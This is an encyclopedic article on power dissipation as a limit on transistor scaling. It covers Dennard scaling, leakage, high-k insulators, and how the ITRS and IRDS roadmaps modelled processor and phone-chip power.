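# Power dissipation as a limit on chip scaling in semiconductor industry roadmaps

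## Chip power, transistor scaling and the industry roadmaps

Power dissipation is the rate at which a chip turns electrical energy into heat. A processor turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, so a chip that draws 100 watts needs a cooling system that can remove 100 watts. For decades engineers kept power mostly under control by making transistors smaller, because smaller transistors switched faster and used less energy per switch. That method began to fail in the early 2000s, and power has since been one of the main limits on how many transistors a chip can use at once and how fast it can run them.

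Since 1992, chipmakers, their suppliers and academic researchers have published joint roadmaps that set out, year by year for about fifteen years ahead, the transistors and chips the industry would need. The best known is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), whose editions run from 1998 to 2015. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes the ITRS's successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). From 2001 the ITRS working groups treated heat as a limit on chip size, and from 2007 they assumed a fixed ceiling on processor power.

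### The power equation

A digital chip consists of logic gates, small circuits of transistors that output a 0 or a 1. Since the mid-1980s most processors have used CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) gates, which pair two kinds of transistor. One kind connects the output to the supply voltage and the other to ground, and in a steady state only one of them conducts, so current flows mainly when the output changes. Older types of gate drew current even when idle, and by the early 1980s one Hewlett-Packard processor dissipated more than 7 watts, which was high for the time. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), CMOS cut the power of a computation more than thirtyfold. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) puts the reduction for a whole processor nearer to tenfold.

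What remains is mostly the cost of charging wires and transistor inputs. Each of these has a capacitance, a measure of how much charge it takes to raise its voltage. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V and discharging it again turns CV² joules into heat. Add up the whole chip, multiply by the number of clock cycles per second, and the result is dynamic power. Leakage power, the product of the supply voltage and the current that seeps through transistors that are switched off, comes on top:

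P = α × C × V² × f + I_leak × V

C is the total capacitance of the chip, V the supply voltage (also written Vdd) and f the clock frequency. The activity factor α is the average share of the capacitance that switches in a clock cycle. *Energy Dissipation and Transport in Nanoscale Devices* (Pop, 2010) adds a third term for the brief moment when both transistors of a gate conduct at once. This term is usually the smallest of the three in a well-designed circuit.

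A hypothetical but plausible processor has a capacitance of 200 nanofarads, an activity factor of 0.1, a supply voltage of 1.2 volts and a clock frequency of 3 gigahertz. Its dynamic power is 0.1 × 200 × 10⁻⁹ × 1.2² × 3 × 10⁹, or about 86 watts. If its idle transistors leak 20 amperes in total, leakage adds 20 × 1.2 = 24 watts, for a total of about 110 watts.

Much of the history of chip power has depended on whether the voltage could keep falling, because dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage. Lowering the clock by 10 percent reduces this chip's dynamic power from 86 to 78 watts, while lowering the voltage by 10 percent reduces it to 70. A lower voltage also makes transistors slower, so designers tend to lower the clock and the voltage together. Dynamic power then falls to 63 watts, a saving of 27 percent for a 10 percent loss of speed.

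### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published a rule for shrinking transistors. If engineers reduce all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, the electric fields inside it stay the same, and it works as before but is smaller and faster. The industry came to shrink lengths by a factor of about 0.7 at each technology generation (also called a node), such as the step from 90 to 65 nanometres. The table below works through one such step, using the relations from the 1974 paper that the National Research Council reprints.

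| Quantity | Change per generation | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | × 0.7 | the shrink itself |
| Supply and threshold voltage | × 0.7 | lowered in step with length |
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2.04 | 1 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7) |
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | plate area × 0.49, divided by thickness × 0.7 |
| Current per transistor | × 0.7 | follows from constant fields |
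| Switching delay, CV/I | × 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.43 | 1 ÷ 0.7 |
| Energy per switching event, CV² | × 0.34 | 0.7 × 0.7² |
| Power per transistor, CV²f | × 0.49 | 0.34 × 1.43 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1.00 | 0.49 × 2.04 |

The capacitance line is the least obvious. A transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off) forms a capacitor with the silicon beneath it, separated by a thin insulating layer. Halving the gate's area halves the capacitance, but thinning the insulator raises it again, so it ends up at 0.7 times its previous value. Wire capacitance falls by the same factor because the wires get shorter. The energy per switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to about a third. With twice as many transistors, each switching 1.43 times as often, total switching power stays the same.

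One ideal shrink of the example processor gives a chip half the size that runs at 4.3 gigahertz and uses 42 watts for switching. Two copies fit in the old area and together use about the original 86 watts, so chip designers got about 2.9 times as many switching events per second from the same area and power. No other technique available to the industry offered gains this large without using more area or power, so the failure of the rule had wide effects.

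### Scaling as the industry practised it

Power density, the power per unit of chip area, rose for years while chipmakers were still nominally following Dennard's rule. According to the 2001 edition of the ITRS, supply voltage had historically fallen to 0.85 of its previous value each generation, instead of the ideal 0.7, and clock frequency had doubled instead of rising by the ideal factor of 1.43. Capacitance per square centimetre rises by a factor of 2.04 × 0.7 = 1.43 in either case. Power density therefore rises by a factor of 1.43 × 0.85² × 2 = 2.06 per generation, or about 18 over four generations.

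The voltage figure averages over two different periods. According to Horowitz and colleagues, chips ran at 5 volts from the 2-micrometre generation of the early 1980s to the 0.5-micrometre generation of the mid-1990s, because new chips had to work in existing systems. The voltage then fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130-nanometre generation. Over the two periods together, it fell from 5 volts to 1.3 in nearly eight generations. This is equivalent to multiplying it by about 0.84 each generation, close to the number in the roadmap.

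Clock speeds rose faster than transistor speeds because designers divided a processor's work into shorter steps, a method called pipelining. The National Research Council measured the clock cycle in units of one standard gate delay, which removes the effect of faster transistors from the comparison. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 such delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 in 2003 and 2004. Dennard's rule assumes that this number stays constant. The extra speed required much more power. Built in the same technology, Intel's Pentium 4 would be about 6 times as fast as its i486 of 1989 and would draw about 23 times the power. The industry could also make this gain only once, since a cycle needs some minimum number of gates to do anything useful.

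Horowitz and colleagues estimate that microprocessor power density rose about thirtyfold over the period they studied. Pop notes that the push for higher clock speeds ended when processors reached roughly 100 watts per square centimetre, ten times the power density of a typical hot plate.

Overly fast clocks were only one cause of the rising power density. The voltage had also almost stopped falling by then, so designers could not hold power density constant again just by returning to frequency increases of 1.43 times per generation. That would have required the voltage to fall to 0.7 times its previous value each generation.

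### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, Vth. Below the threshold, an energy barrier blocks most of the current, and the gate voltage lowers that barrier. Electrons in a warm material have a spread of energies, so a few always have enough to cross it. Their number falls exponentially with the barrier's height, on a scale that depends only on temperature. This scale is kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. At room temperature it is about 26 millivolts.

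In an ideal transistor at room temperature, lowering the threshold voltage by 26 millivolts multiplies the leakage by e (about 2.7). Lowering it by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by 10, because 26 × ln 10 is about 60. A cut of 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by 10^(100/60), or about 46.

The gate of a real transistor controls the barrier imperfectly. The National Research Council corrects for this with a factor of about 1.3, which raises the 60 millivolts per tenfold change in leakage to 78 at room temperature. On a chip running at 100 degrees Celsius, where kT/q is about 32 millivolts, the figure is 96, close to the same study's rule of thumb of tenfold leakage for every 100 millivolts. At that rate, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies leakage by 10, rather than the 46 implied by 60 millivolts, but a real transistor also needs a higher threshold than an ideal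 one to reach the same low leakage.

Leakage was negligible for a long time because threshold voltages were around 800 millivolts. With the National Research Council's constant of about 1 microampere per micrometre of transistor width, and a tenfold rise in leakage for every 100-millivolt drop in threshold, a chip with 100 million micrometres of idle transistor width would leak one microampere in total at 800 millivolts. The same chip would leak 0.1 amperes at 300 millivolts and 10 amperes at 100 millivolts, enough that the cooling design must account for it. By the 90-nanometre generation, leakage had begun to add noticeably to total chip power.

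Lowering the supply voltage alone was not acceptable for long, and neither was lowering the threshold with it. A gate's speed depends on the current its transistors deliver, which is roughly proportional to the difference between the supply voltage and the threshold. Suppose a chip starts with a supply of 1.2 volts and a threshold of 0.3 volts. If the supply is multiplied by 0.7 each generation while the threshold stays the same, the difference is 14 percent smaller than under Dennard's rule after one generation, 35 percent smaller after two and 64 percent smaller after three. If the threshold also follows the rule, it drops by about 200 millivolts in three generations and the leakage per micrometre rises roughly ninetyfold.

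The practical answer was to optimise the supply and threshold voltages together. Horowitz and colleagues showed that for any supply voltage, one threshold voltage minimises total energy at a given speed, and that leakage at this point is about 30 percent of dynamic power. For a simple 90-nanometre gate, the best threshold was nearly the same at both supply voltages, 189 millivolts at 0.7 volts and 182 millivolts at 1 volt. On this view, designers deliberately accepted the large leakage of fast chips because a higher threshold would have required a higher supply voltage, which would have added more dynamic power than the reduced leakage saved.

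Pop gives leakage a higher share, saying it contributed about as much as switching to the power of an average processor around 2010. The two accounts are compatible because total energy near the minimum that Horowitz and colleagues found changes by less than 10 percent as leakage goes from 20 to 100 percent of active power.

As Horowitz and colleagues point out, Dennard's group noted in its 1974 paper that kT/q does not shrink with the transistor and that leakage therefore limits how far the threshold voltage can fall. For about three decades, thresholds were high enough that the industry could ignore this limit.

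Changing the transistor's material helps little because the limit comes from the thermal spread of the electrons' energies. Nanotube, nanowire and graphene transistors all switch current by moving an energy barrier, and the National Research Council expected similar limits for all of them. Cooling the chip makes its transistors switch more sharply, but for small and medium-sized systems the refrigeration usually costs more than it saves. Transistors that use quantum tunnelling instead of a thermal barrier could in principle switch more sharply, but their currents tend to be too small for fast logic.

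When voltage no longer falls with each shrink, power density rises. Capacitance per unit of area still increases by a factor of 1.43 per generation. If the clock frequency increases by the same factor, power density doubles, and total power stays constant only if the area is halved. If the clock frequency stays the same, power density still rises by 43 percent per generation.

### Gate-oxide tunnelling and the high-k remedy

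A second kind of leakage, through the insulator under the gate, became a threat in the same years. The insulator was a film of silicon dioxide, and Dennard's rule required it to get thinner with each generation. Electrons that lack the energy to cross such a film can still tunnel through it if it is thin enough. Paolo Gargini, who led technology strategy at Intel and later chaired the IRDS, recounts in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (2023) that Carver Mead of Caltech had calculated as early as 1971 that this current would become a practical problem at a thickness of around 5 nanometres. Lower voltages let the industry make the film thinner than that, but by the late 1990s the trend, if extrapolated, would have reduced its thickness to zero by 2005. Gargini writes that Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore had been asking since 1991 what the industry intended to do about the problem,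 and that nobody was willing to act.

Chipmakers reduced gate leakage by changing the insulator. The gate's control of the transistor depends on its capacitance, which is proportional to the dielectric constant of the insulating film (κ, or "k") divided by its thickness. Silicon dioxide has a dielectric constant of 3.9, while hafnium-based materials reach about 20, so a hafnium-based film can be roughly five times as thick and give the same capacitance. Because tunnelling falls off exponentially with thickness, the thicker film leaks much less. Chipmakers combined these "high-k" films with metal gate electrodes, and the combination reached production in 2007.

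High-k insulators eased the tunnelling problem but did not reduce the flow of electrons over the barrier inside the transistor, so they could not bring back the earlier decline in voltage. Tunnelling also remained a problem. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013) still listed further thinning of the insulator as a difficult near-term challenge, partly because materials with an even higher dielectric constant tend to hold electrons back less well.

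### From the US roadmap to the ITRS

The thinning gate insulator also led the industry to make its roadmap international. The idea of a roadmap goes back to Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year, a pace he revised in 1975 to every two years. *Roadmapping of Nanoelectronics for the New Electronics Industry* (Gargini, Balestra and Hayashi, 2021) describes how US companies, universities and government bodies agreed in 1991 to write the first joint roadmap, setting out what the next 15 years would require. They set up eleven technology working groups and published the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors in 1992, with new editions in 1994 and 1997.

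By then it was clear that the transistor needed a complete redesign and that no country would pay for it alone. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the American one, and the first ITRS appeared in 1998 as a revision of the 1997 US document. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS* (2022) records full revisions in odd-numbered years and partial ones in even-numbered years until 2013. Gargini credits the ITRS with mobilising the research that put three changes into production: strained silicon in 2003, high-k films with metal gates in 2007 and fin-shaped transistors in 2011. He helped run the effort, so this is an insider's account, but the dates of the three changes are not in dispute.

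A committee with two to four members from each of the five regions made all decisions about the ITRS. Working groups, which had grown in number from 11 to 17 by 2013, wrote the technical chapters. Twelve of them covered the stages from chip design to packaging, and five covered subjects common to several stages, such as measurement and device modelling. Their members came from chipmakers, equipment and materials suppliers, government laboratories and universities, in proportions that varied by subject. Suppliers were strongly represented in lithography (the printing of patterns on silicon), and academic researchers had a larger share in the group on experimental devices. Each edition carried a notice that it was for technology assessment only, without regard to the commercial prospects of any product.

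Many of these groups worked on power. In 2013 the ITRS committee called power management "the primary issue across most application segments". It reasoned that the number of transistors doubled with each generation while the heat a package could shed at reasonable cost stayed almost flat.

### Tables, requirements and colours

The core of each edition was its tables. The Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics tables summarized the main figures, and each chapter had more detailed tables. The columns were years, running about fifteen years ahead, and each row held one quantity, such as the supply voltage or the length of a transistor gate. Each entry was a requirement, the value the industry would need to reach that year to stay on trend, and not a forecast that it would do so. However, the IEEE's *What is the IRDS™?* describes the successor roadmap as "a set of predictions".

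The colour of a table cell showed how close the industry was to a solution. White meant that manufacturable solutions existed and companies were refining them. Yellow meant that engineers knew of a manufacturable solution but had not yet put it into production. Red meant that nobody knew of one. Red cells were mostly in the columns for later years, on the right of a table, and people in the industry called the point where they filled a whole column the "red brick wall".

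The colours of the roadmap's table cells are easy to overlook when others quote the numbers. A low supply voltage in a red cell ten years out meant that the trend required that voltage but no known transistor could deliver it. This was a serious problem for power projections because dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage. A dynamic power figure that assumes 0.7 volts is about 30 percent too low if the industry only gets down to 0.84 volts.

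### The IRDS and its standing in 2026

By 2012 phone makers and other system companies had come to set the industry's requirements for chips, and many of them used contract manufacturers to make their designs. At a meeting in Taiwan that December the ITRS committee decided to reorganise. It replaced the working groups with seven focus teams and called the result ITRS 2.0, which became the edition dated 2015 and appeared in 2016. In May 2016 the effort moved to the IEEE and took its present name, IRDS. The IEEE counts the 2017 edition as the first IRDS, after a set of white papers in 2016.

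The new roadmap kept the 15-year horizon and a cycle of full editions every two years with smaller updates in between. It covers more topics, including data centres, communications and quantum computing, and the number of focus teams grew from 13 in 2021 to 15 in 2023. The More Moore team continues the old work on transistors. Its chapter in the IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) sets out what logic and memory chips need over 15 years to keep improving in power, performance, area and cost.

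Korea and Taiwan had seats on the ITRS committee, but the 2023 IRDS committee listed members only from Europe, Japan and the United States. This affects how much weight the roadmap's figures carry, because Samsung and TSMC, which together manufacture most of the world's advanced logic chips, are based in Korea and Taiwan. Individual engineers from those companies may still contribute to the focus teams, but the roadmap no longer has the two regions' formal backing.

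The newest version is the 2025 Update, the last edition listed on the IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* page in August 2026. The latest full revision is the 2024 Edition, whose chapters were not all released together. The record for its measurement chapter, *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2024 Metrology* (Obeng, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025), is dated July 2025. Work on the transistor chapter, More Moore, also continued. In November 2025 an IEEE webinar on that roadmap, *Drivers and realms of distributed AI computing with More Moore* (2025), covered how AI systems can keep growing over the next 15 years under tight limits on power and heat.

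## How the roadmaps calculated a processor's power

The power figures in the ITRS came from calculations on model chips. In 2001 the roadmap's design working group introduced a chapter on "system drivers", a small set of representative products such as a server processor and a handheld device. For each product the group calculated how size, transistor count, clock frequency and power would change over fifteen years. The other working groups took many of their targets from these results. The device group, for example, used the microprocessor's projected clock frequency to work out how fast transistors had to switch. An assumption about processor power could therefore affect the requirements for transistors, wiring, packaging and test equipment.

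The roadmap's design group had more than 50 contributors from industry and universities, according to Andrew Kahng's *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013). Kahng co-chaired the group for about a decade, and his students at the University of California, San Diego did much of the modelling. Jeong and Kahng published the framework behind the 2009 edition's microprocessor (MPU) figures in *A power-constrained MPU roadmap for the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* (2009). The 2011 and 2013 editions used the same basic method with different numbers.

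The method starts from a fixed chip area and calculates how many transistors fit into it. It then estimates the watts per square millimetre for logic and for memory, and adds up the power over the chip.

### Chip area and transistor counts

The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2011) fixed the area of the server processor at 260 square millimetres and that of the desktop processor at 140 for every year of the roadmap. It measured the circuits on these chips in units of F, half the distance between neighbouring lines in the chip's lowest wiring layer. F shrinks with each technology generation, but a circuit's layout stays much the same when drawn in units of F. The circuit's area is therefore a constant times F², and the roadmap called this constant the A-factor.

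For logic, the group used a two-input gate with four transistors. Its layout is 9F wide and 20F high, or 180F², which the group lowered to 175F² after comparing it with circuit libraries in production. For memory, it used the six-transistor cell of SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that processors use as cache. That cell measures 6F by 10F, or 60F². The group then added 100 percent to the logic area for empty space between gates and 60 percent to the memory area for the circuits that read and write the cells.

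The roadmaps started their transistor counts from a 2007 server processor with four cores of 50 million transistors each and 16 megabytes of cache. With each generation, the number of cores and the number of transistors per core both grew by a factor of 1.4, so the logic doubled. The cache and the transistor density also doubled, so the cores and cache always fit into the same area.

These rules are enough to reconstruct the model chip for 2013, three doublings later. The 2011 edition lists F as 27 nanometres for that year.

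| Step | Logic | Cache memory |
|---|---|---|
| Content in 2007 | 4 cores × 50 million transistors | 16 megabytes |
| Content in 2013 | 1.6 billion transistors | 128 megabytes, or 7.25 billion transistors |
| Number of cells | 0.4 billion gates | 1.21 billion memory cells |
| Area of one cell | 175F² = 0.128 µm² | 60F² = 0.044 µm² |
| Area with overhead | 0.255 µm² | 0.070 µm² |
| Total area | 102 mm² | 85 mm² |

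The transistor counts match those that *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* (Chan, Kahng and colleagues, 2014) lists for the 2011 edition. Logic and memory take up 187 of the 260 square millimetres. The other 73 are what the roadmap calls integration overhead, the white space that designers leave between a chip's large blocks.

The A-factors strongly affect the result. Until the 2009 edition the group had used 320F² for a logic gate, almost twice the later value. According to the 2011 edition, the lower A-factors were a fundamental reason the model's server chip became smaller than the 310 square millimetres it had measured in 2001. The revision corrected the model and did not change the size of real chips. The group had compared its model with newer products and found that gates took up less space than it had assumed.

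### From area to watts

The model's power equation is a sum over the logic area S_logic and the memory area S_mem:

P = (D_dyn,logic + D_leak,logic) × S_logic + (D_dyn,mem + D_leak,mem) × S_mem

Each D is a power density in watts per square millimetre. Its dynamic and leakage parts come from the usual power equation, with capacitance and off-current (leakage through switched-off transistors) taken per square millimetre.

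The design group took the supply voltage, transistor capacitance and off-current from the device group's chapter, and the wire capacitance from the chapter on wiring. An overly optimistic supply voltage in the device tables therefore made the processor's calculated power too low.

The design group made its own estimates of the activity factor, the share of capacitance that switches in each cycle. For the handheld chip in the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), it assumed 10 percent for logic. For memory, it considered a 16-megabit grid of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and assumed that one access uses 16 columns, which gives 16 ÷ 4,096, or about 0.4 percent.

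This 25-fold difference makes memory the easiest way to fill a chip without exceeding a power limit. In 2011 the group described more on-chip memory as an "easy" path to controlling leakage and total power. But a larger cache only reduces the time the processor spends waiting for data, and each additional megabyte helps less.

By 2011 the group had added two more assumptions to the logic part of the model, both of which lower the calculated power. It assumed that only 10 percent of logic cells use fast transistors with a low threshold voltage, which leak the most, and that the rest use slower ones. It also multiplied the activity of gates that are not on the chip's slowest signal paths by 0.33. But for its model of a game-console chip, the group warned that real leakage would be much higher than calculated because transistors vary and chips run hot.

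### The 2001 warning

Before 2001, chip size varied in the microprocessor model. The 2001 edition fixed the server chip at 310 square millimetres and the desktop chip at 140, and the group gave power and cost as the reasons. A larger chip could hold more logic, but the package could not remove enough heat for the chip to use that logic efficiently. A larger chip could also hold more memory, but beyond some point the extra cache would not be worth its cost.

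The group then projected that, if designers went on as before, processors would exceed the power limits of their packages by a factor of more than 20 by the end of the roadmap, in 2016. A footnote on the server chip in the same chapter gives a factor of nearly 30. The group expected affordable air cooling to reach about 50 watts per square centimetre, or 155 watts for a chip of 310 square millimetres. A processor at 20 times that limit would dissipate more than 3 kilowatts.

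Leakage explains much of the calculated power. In the 2001 device table, the off-current of a high-performance transistor rises from about 0.01 microamperes per micrometre of width in 2001 to 10 in 2016, while the supply voltage falls from 1.2 to 0.4 volts. Each micrometre of transistor width would therefore leak about 300 times as much power in 2016 as in 2001. The design group's own clock projections contributed to this increase, because the device group had treated past clock trends as a requirement for switching speed, and transistors that fast needed a very low threshold voltage and an extremely thin gate insulator.

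The group called the difference between the calculated power and the allowed power the "power management gap". It worked out the gap in most detail for a handheld organiser with a power limit of 0.1 watts, which is what a 140-gram battery storing 120 watt-hours per kilogram can supply for a week. In standby the device could use only 2.1 milliwatts. The group calculated the chip's power for two kinds of transistor, one designed for low operating power and one for low standby power. It published the gap as the excess divided by the limit, so the ratios below are its values plus one.

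| Calculated power ÷ allowed power | 2001 | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power, low-operating-power transistors | 0.94 | 2.0 | 24 |
| Total power, low-standby-power transistors | 0.81 | 2.4 | 15 |
| Standby power, low-operating-power transistors | 1.9 | 16 | 830 |
| Standby power, low-standby-power transistors | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.2 |

Both chips fit the total limit in 2001, but neither does by 2007. The low-standby-power transistor has a threshold of 0.45 volts in 2016, so it barely leaks, but it needs a supply of 0.9 volts and uses most of its energy on switching. The low-operating-power transistor runs at 0.6 volts with a threshold of 0.22 volts. This saves switching energy, but the transistor leaks far too much in standby. The group expected real chips to combine several kinds of transistor. It also treated its totals as lower bounds, because some logic would need faster transistors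 that leak more than either of these.

The ratios show how much power designers would have to save through better circuits, chip organisation and software, on top of what smaller transistors offered. They are not forecasts of what a product would draw, since nobody would sell an organiser that uses 2.45 watts on a 0.1-watt budget. The 20-fold warning is also a measure of the savings needed. It cannot be judged by the power of actual processors in 2016, because designers had changed their methods by then, as the group had asked.

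In the same edition the group pointed to parallel processing as one such method. Two cores at half the frequency and half the voltage can do the same number of operations as one core at full speed. Their dynamic power is 2 × ½² × ½, or a quarter of the original. This saving depends on halving the voltage. If the voltage can only fall by 20 percent, the two cores still use 64 percent of the original power.

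### The constant-power model

In 2001 the group calculated a processor's power and then compared it with the limit. From the 2007 edition on, it used the limit as an input to the calculation. According to the 2011 edition, processor makers had stopped raising the maximum power of their chips at about 120 watts because of reliability and the cost of packages and cooling. Kahng gives the limit as 130 watts per chip, but the difference does not matter for the projections, which depend on power staying flat.

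Because area and power were both fixed, the group reset the clock frequency to 4.7 gigahertz in 2007 and limited its growth to 1.25 times per generation, compared with the doubling it had assumed up to 2000. Even this slower growth would have exceeded the constant power budget, so the group added a "Design Factor" to represent the power savings that designers would find beyond those from better transistors. For dynamic power, the factor cuts the switching activity per unit of area by 15 percent in each generation.

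An example shows how much of the reduction in power comes from the Design Factor and how much must come from a lower voltage. Suppose capacitance per unit area rises by the usual factor of about 1.4 per generation.

| Change over one generation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Capacitance per unit of area | × 1.40 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.25 |
| Activity factor | × 0.85 |
| Dynamic power at constant voltage | × 1.49 |
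| Voltage needed for constant power | × 0.82 |

The last row follows from 1 ÷ √1.49 = 0.82. If the voltage stays the same, a processor that spends 120 watts on switching needs 179 watts one generation later and about 870 watts after five. The reduction in activity almost cancels the rise in frequency, since 1.25 × 0.85 is 1.06, but only a lower voltage can make up for the extra capacitance. The required factor of 0.82 is a slightly larger cut than the industry's historical 0.85 per generation, and by this time the supply voltage had almost stopped falling.

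The factor of 1.4 is based on constant capacitance per micrometre of transistor width, but in the 2001 device table this capacitance drops from 1.26 to 0.59 femtofarads between 2001 and 2016, or about 14 percent per generation. If total capacitance fell at that rate, the factor would be about 1.2 instead of 1.4, and a voltage factor of 0.88 would be enough. Total capacitance is unlikely to fall that fast, because the capacitance of wires per unit of length changes much less.

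The source of the 15 percent was less certain. The group listed better partitioning of functions across the chip, smaller gates where speed does not matter, and clock gating, which stops the clock signal to idle circuits, as possible sources. It considered the Design Factor conservative because the transistors in the roadmap could run faster than the projected clock, and designers could trade this spare speed for lower power, for instance with smaller gates. The group argued that the saving would be more than proportional to the speed given up.

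Kahng later called the reduction in activity "magic, design-based" and explained that the group had to add it to keep the processor's power flat. The group therefore chose the reduction to make its other assumptions consistent and did not derive it from a measured trend. Kahng gives yearly rates of 8 percent growth in frequency and 5 percent decline in activity. Over a three-year generation, these rates multiply frequency by 1.26 and activity by 0.86, which match the factors in the 2011 edition after rounding.

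Kahng also explains why the group did not set frequency growth to zero, although it knew that the clock speeds of real processors were already flattening in 2007. The group worried that a flat clock in the roadmap would stall work on the faster transistors and circuits that other kinds of chip needed. This is a defensible reason for a document that coordinates research, but it makes the roadmap less reliable as a prediction of processor clock speeds, so the 4.7 gigahertz and 25 percent growth figures were not the industry's best guess.

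The assumption is also weak because it has to hold year after year. In the 2013 edition, the activity factor starts at 0.10 and falls by 5 percent a year, reaching 0.046 in 2028. Clock gating can remove a lot of wasted switching when designers first apply it, but it can save little more once the clock no longer reaches idle circuits. A lower activity factor can also mean that more of the chip is idle. The power equation gives the same wattage for a chip that does its work with less switching and for a chip with half of its circuits idle.

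### The 2013 recalibration

Until 2011 the group checked its model against data sheets, company white papers and published photographs of chips, which rarely give the dimensions of individual circuits. For the 2013 edition, Chan and colleagues used reports on the 65 to 20 nanometre manufacturing generations by Chipworks, a company that took commercial chips apart and measured their structures. The memory cell had stayed at 60F² throughout. The logic gate had become more compact, reaching 155F² in the newest generation, so the group adopted this value for the gate.

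According to the ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013), the number of transistors per square millimetre in finished chips had grown by only 1.6 times per generation since 2007, although manufacturers could print features small enough for the traditional factor of 2. Over three generations, that gives 4.1 times the starting density instead of 8, so chips used about half of the density that printing technology offered. The ITRS named several causes. Designers left larger safety margins against ageing and variation between transistors, and they often had to use larger gates and wider spacing than the minimum to make a circuit fast or reliable. Processors also contained more circuits outside the cores, such as memory controllers and graphics units. These "uncore" parts took up about 30 percent of a processor's area, and earlier models had not counted them separately.

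The wires were also larger than the roadmap had projected. The 2013 edition raised F for that year from 27 to 40 nanometres and slowed its decline by a full generation up to 2019. A memory cell of 60F² is 2.2 times as large at 40 nanometres as at 27, so the model's chip would have had to grow very quickly to keep adding transistors. To hold the area of the server chip near 260 square millimetres, the group introduced "design-based equivalent scaling", meaning gains from better design instead of smaller features. The model applies this as a factor that shrinks the circuits by 7 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and then stays at 0.63. This recovers one generation of density growth, since 1 ÷ 1.6 is about 0.63. The roadmap describes the projection as optimistic. The model now assumed design savings for both power and area.

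Recalibration also changed what the model server chip consisted of in its starting year.

| Model server chip in 2013 | 2011 edition | 2013 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Logic transistors | 1.60 billion | 3.68 billion |
| Memory transistors | 7.25 billion | 3.46 billion |
| All transistors | 8.85 billion | 7.14 billion |
| Chip area | 260 mm² | 260 mm² |

The newer model has fewer transistors in total but more than twice as many in logic circuits, which raises dynamic power because logic switches far more often than memory. Chan and colleagues extrapolated the new total from an Intel server processor released in 2007, multiplying its transistor count by 1.6 per generation up to 2013.

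The group's choice of chip area fits real servers poorly. Kahng reports that server processors had reached about 530 square millimetres by 2012 and 2013, roughly twice the model's 260, and he expected the next edition to revise the server model substantially. The 2013 edition changed the transistor counts and overheads but kept the same area. A power limit of 120 watts corresponds to 46 watts per square centimetre on the model chip but only 23 on a chip of 530 square millimetres. Makers could therefore build much larger chips than the model allowed by running them at a lower power density. Chan and colleagues describe the models as "centerline" projections, which cannot fit every product. That justifies a poor fit with a single unusual chip, but not with server processors as a class.

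### Power by use: the phone chip

The model calculates a server processor's power only at its maximum clock with an average activity factor. This is reasonable for a server that is busy most of the time, but it works badly for a phone, where most parts of the chip are off at any moment. In the 2013 edition the group therefore calculated the phone chip's power for four kinds of use. It gave each major block of the chip a weight between 0 and 1, multiplied the block's power by its weight and added up the results. In the gaming scenario, for example, the graphics processor has a weight of 1 and the main processor 0.15. During a voice call the graphics processor has a weight of 0.

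| Use of the phone chip | Power in 2013 | Power in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call | 3.5 W | 2.2 W |
| Gaming | 3.2 W | 9.1 W |
| Multimedia | 5.1 W | 8.5 W |
| Maintenance | 1.9 W | 1.2 W |

The projected power for voice calls and maintenance falls between 2013 and 2028, because the blocks they use improve faster than they grow. The projected power for gaming nearly triples, because the group expected the number of graphics cores to rise rapidly. A model with a single scenario would have given only one average trend for the whole chip.

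Chan and colleagues put the usual peak limit for a phone chip at less than 4 watts, so gaming in 2028 would use at least 2.3 times the limit. In the model, multimedia use already exceeded the limit in 2013, the starting year. Phones on sale then could not have sustained such a load, so the model probably overstated how many blocks run hard at the same time. The weights were estimates, and the projected power depends directly on them.

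The same paper concludes that the power management gap had become 20 percent larger than in the 2011 edition, and as evidence it describes the phone chip's gaming power as 20 percent above the earlier roadmap. However, Kahng gives 8.22 watts for the phone chip in 2026, the last year of the 2011 edition, and 9.1 watts is only 11 percent more. The excess over a 4-watt limit does grow by about 20 percent, from 4.2 to 5.1 watts. Either way, the change is small compared with the uncertainty in the model, and it came from corrected inputs rather than a new physical obstacle.

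The 2011 figure of 8.22 watts already included savings from many future techniques, such as running parts of the chip at very low voltages and writing software that takes power into account. Even so, it was about four times the 2 watts that the roadmap required. The number of logic gates on the chip grew 40-fold over the same fifteen years, from 49 million to almost 2 billion, while power rose only from 3.5 to 8.22 watts. The model therefore implied that power per gate would fall by about 94 percent.

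The 2013 edition still used a single scenario for server and desktop processors, calculating their power from one clock frequency, one activity factor and a fixed list of circuits. A real processor changes its voltage and clock many times a second, and its power depends heavily on the program it runs. The model could show whether a typical design would fit a power limit, but not how much performance a chip might gain by running fast briefly and then cooling down, or by using different cores for different tasks.

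### System metrics in ITRS 2.0

The roadmaps' earlier system drivers were single chips, measured by properties such as transistor density, clock frequency and power. But phones and data centres contain many kinds of chip, and a better processor does not always make a better product. The design group therefore made whole systems its drivers in the reorganisation that produced the 2015 edition, ITRS 2.0.

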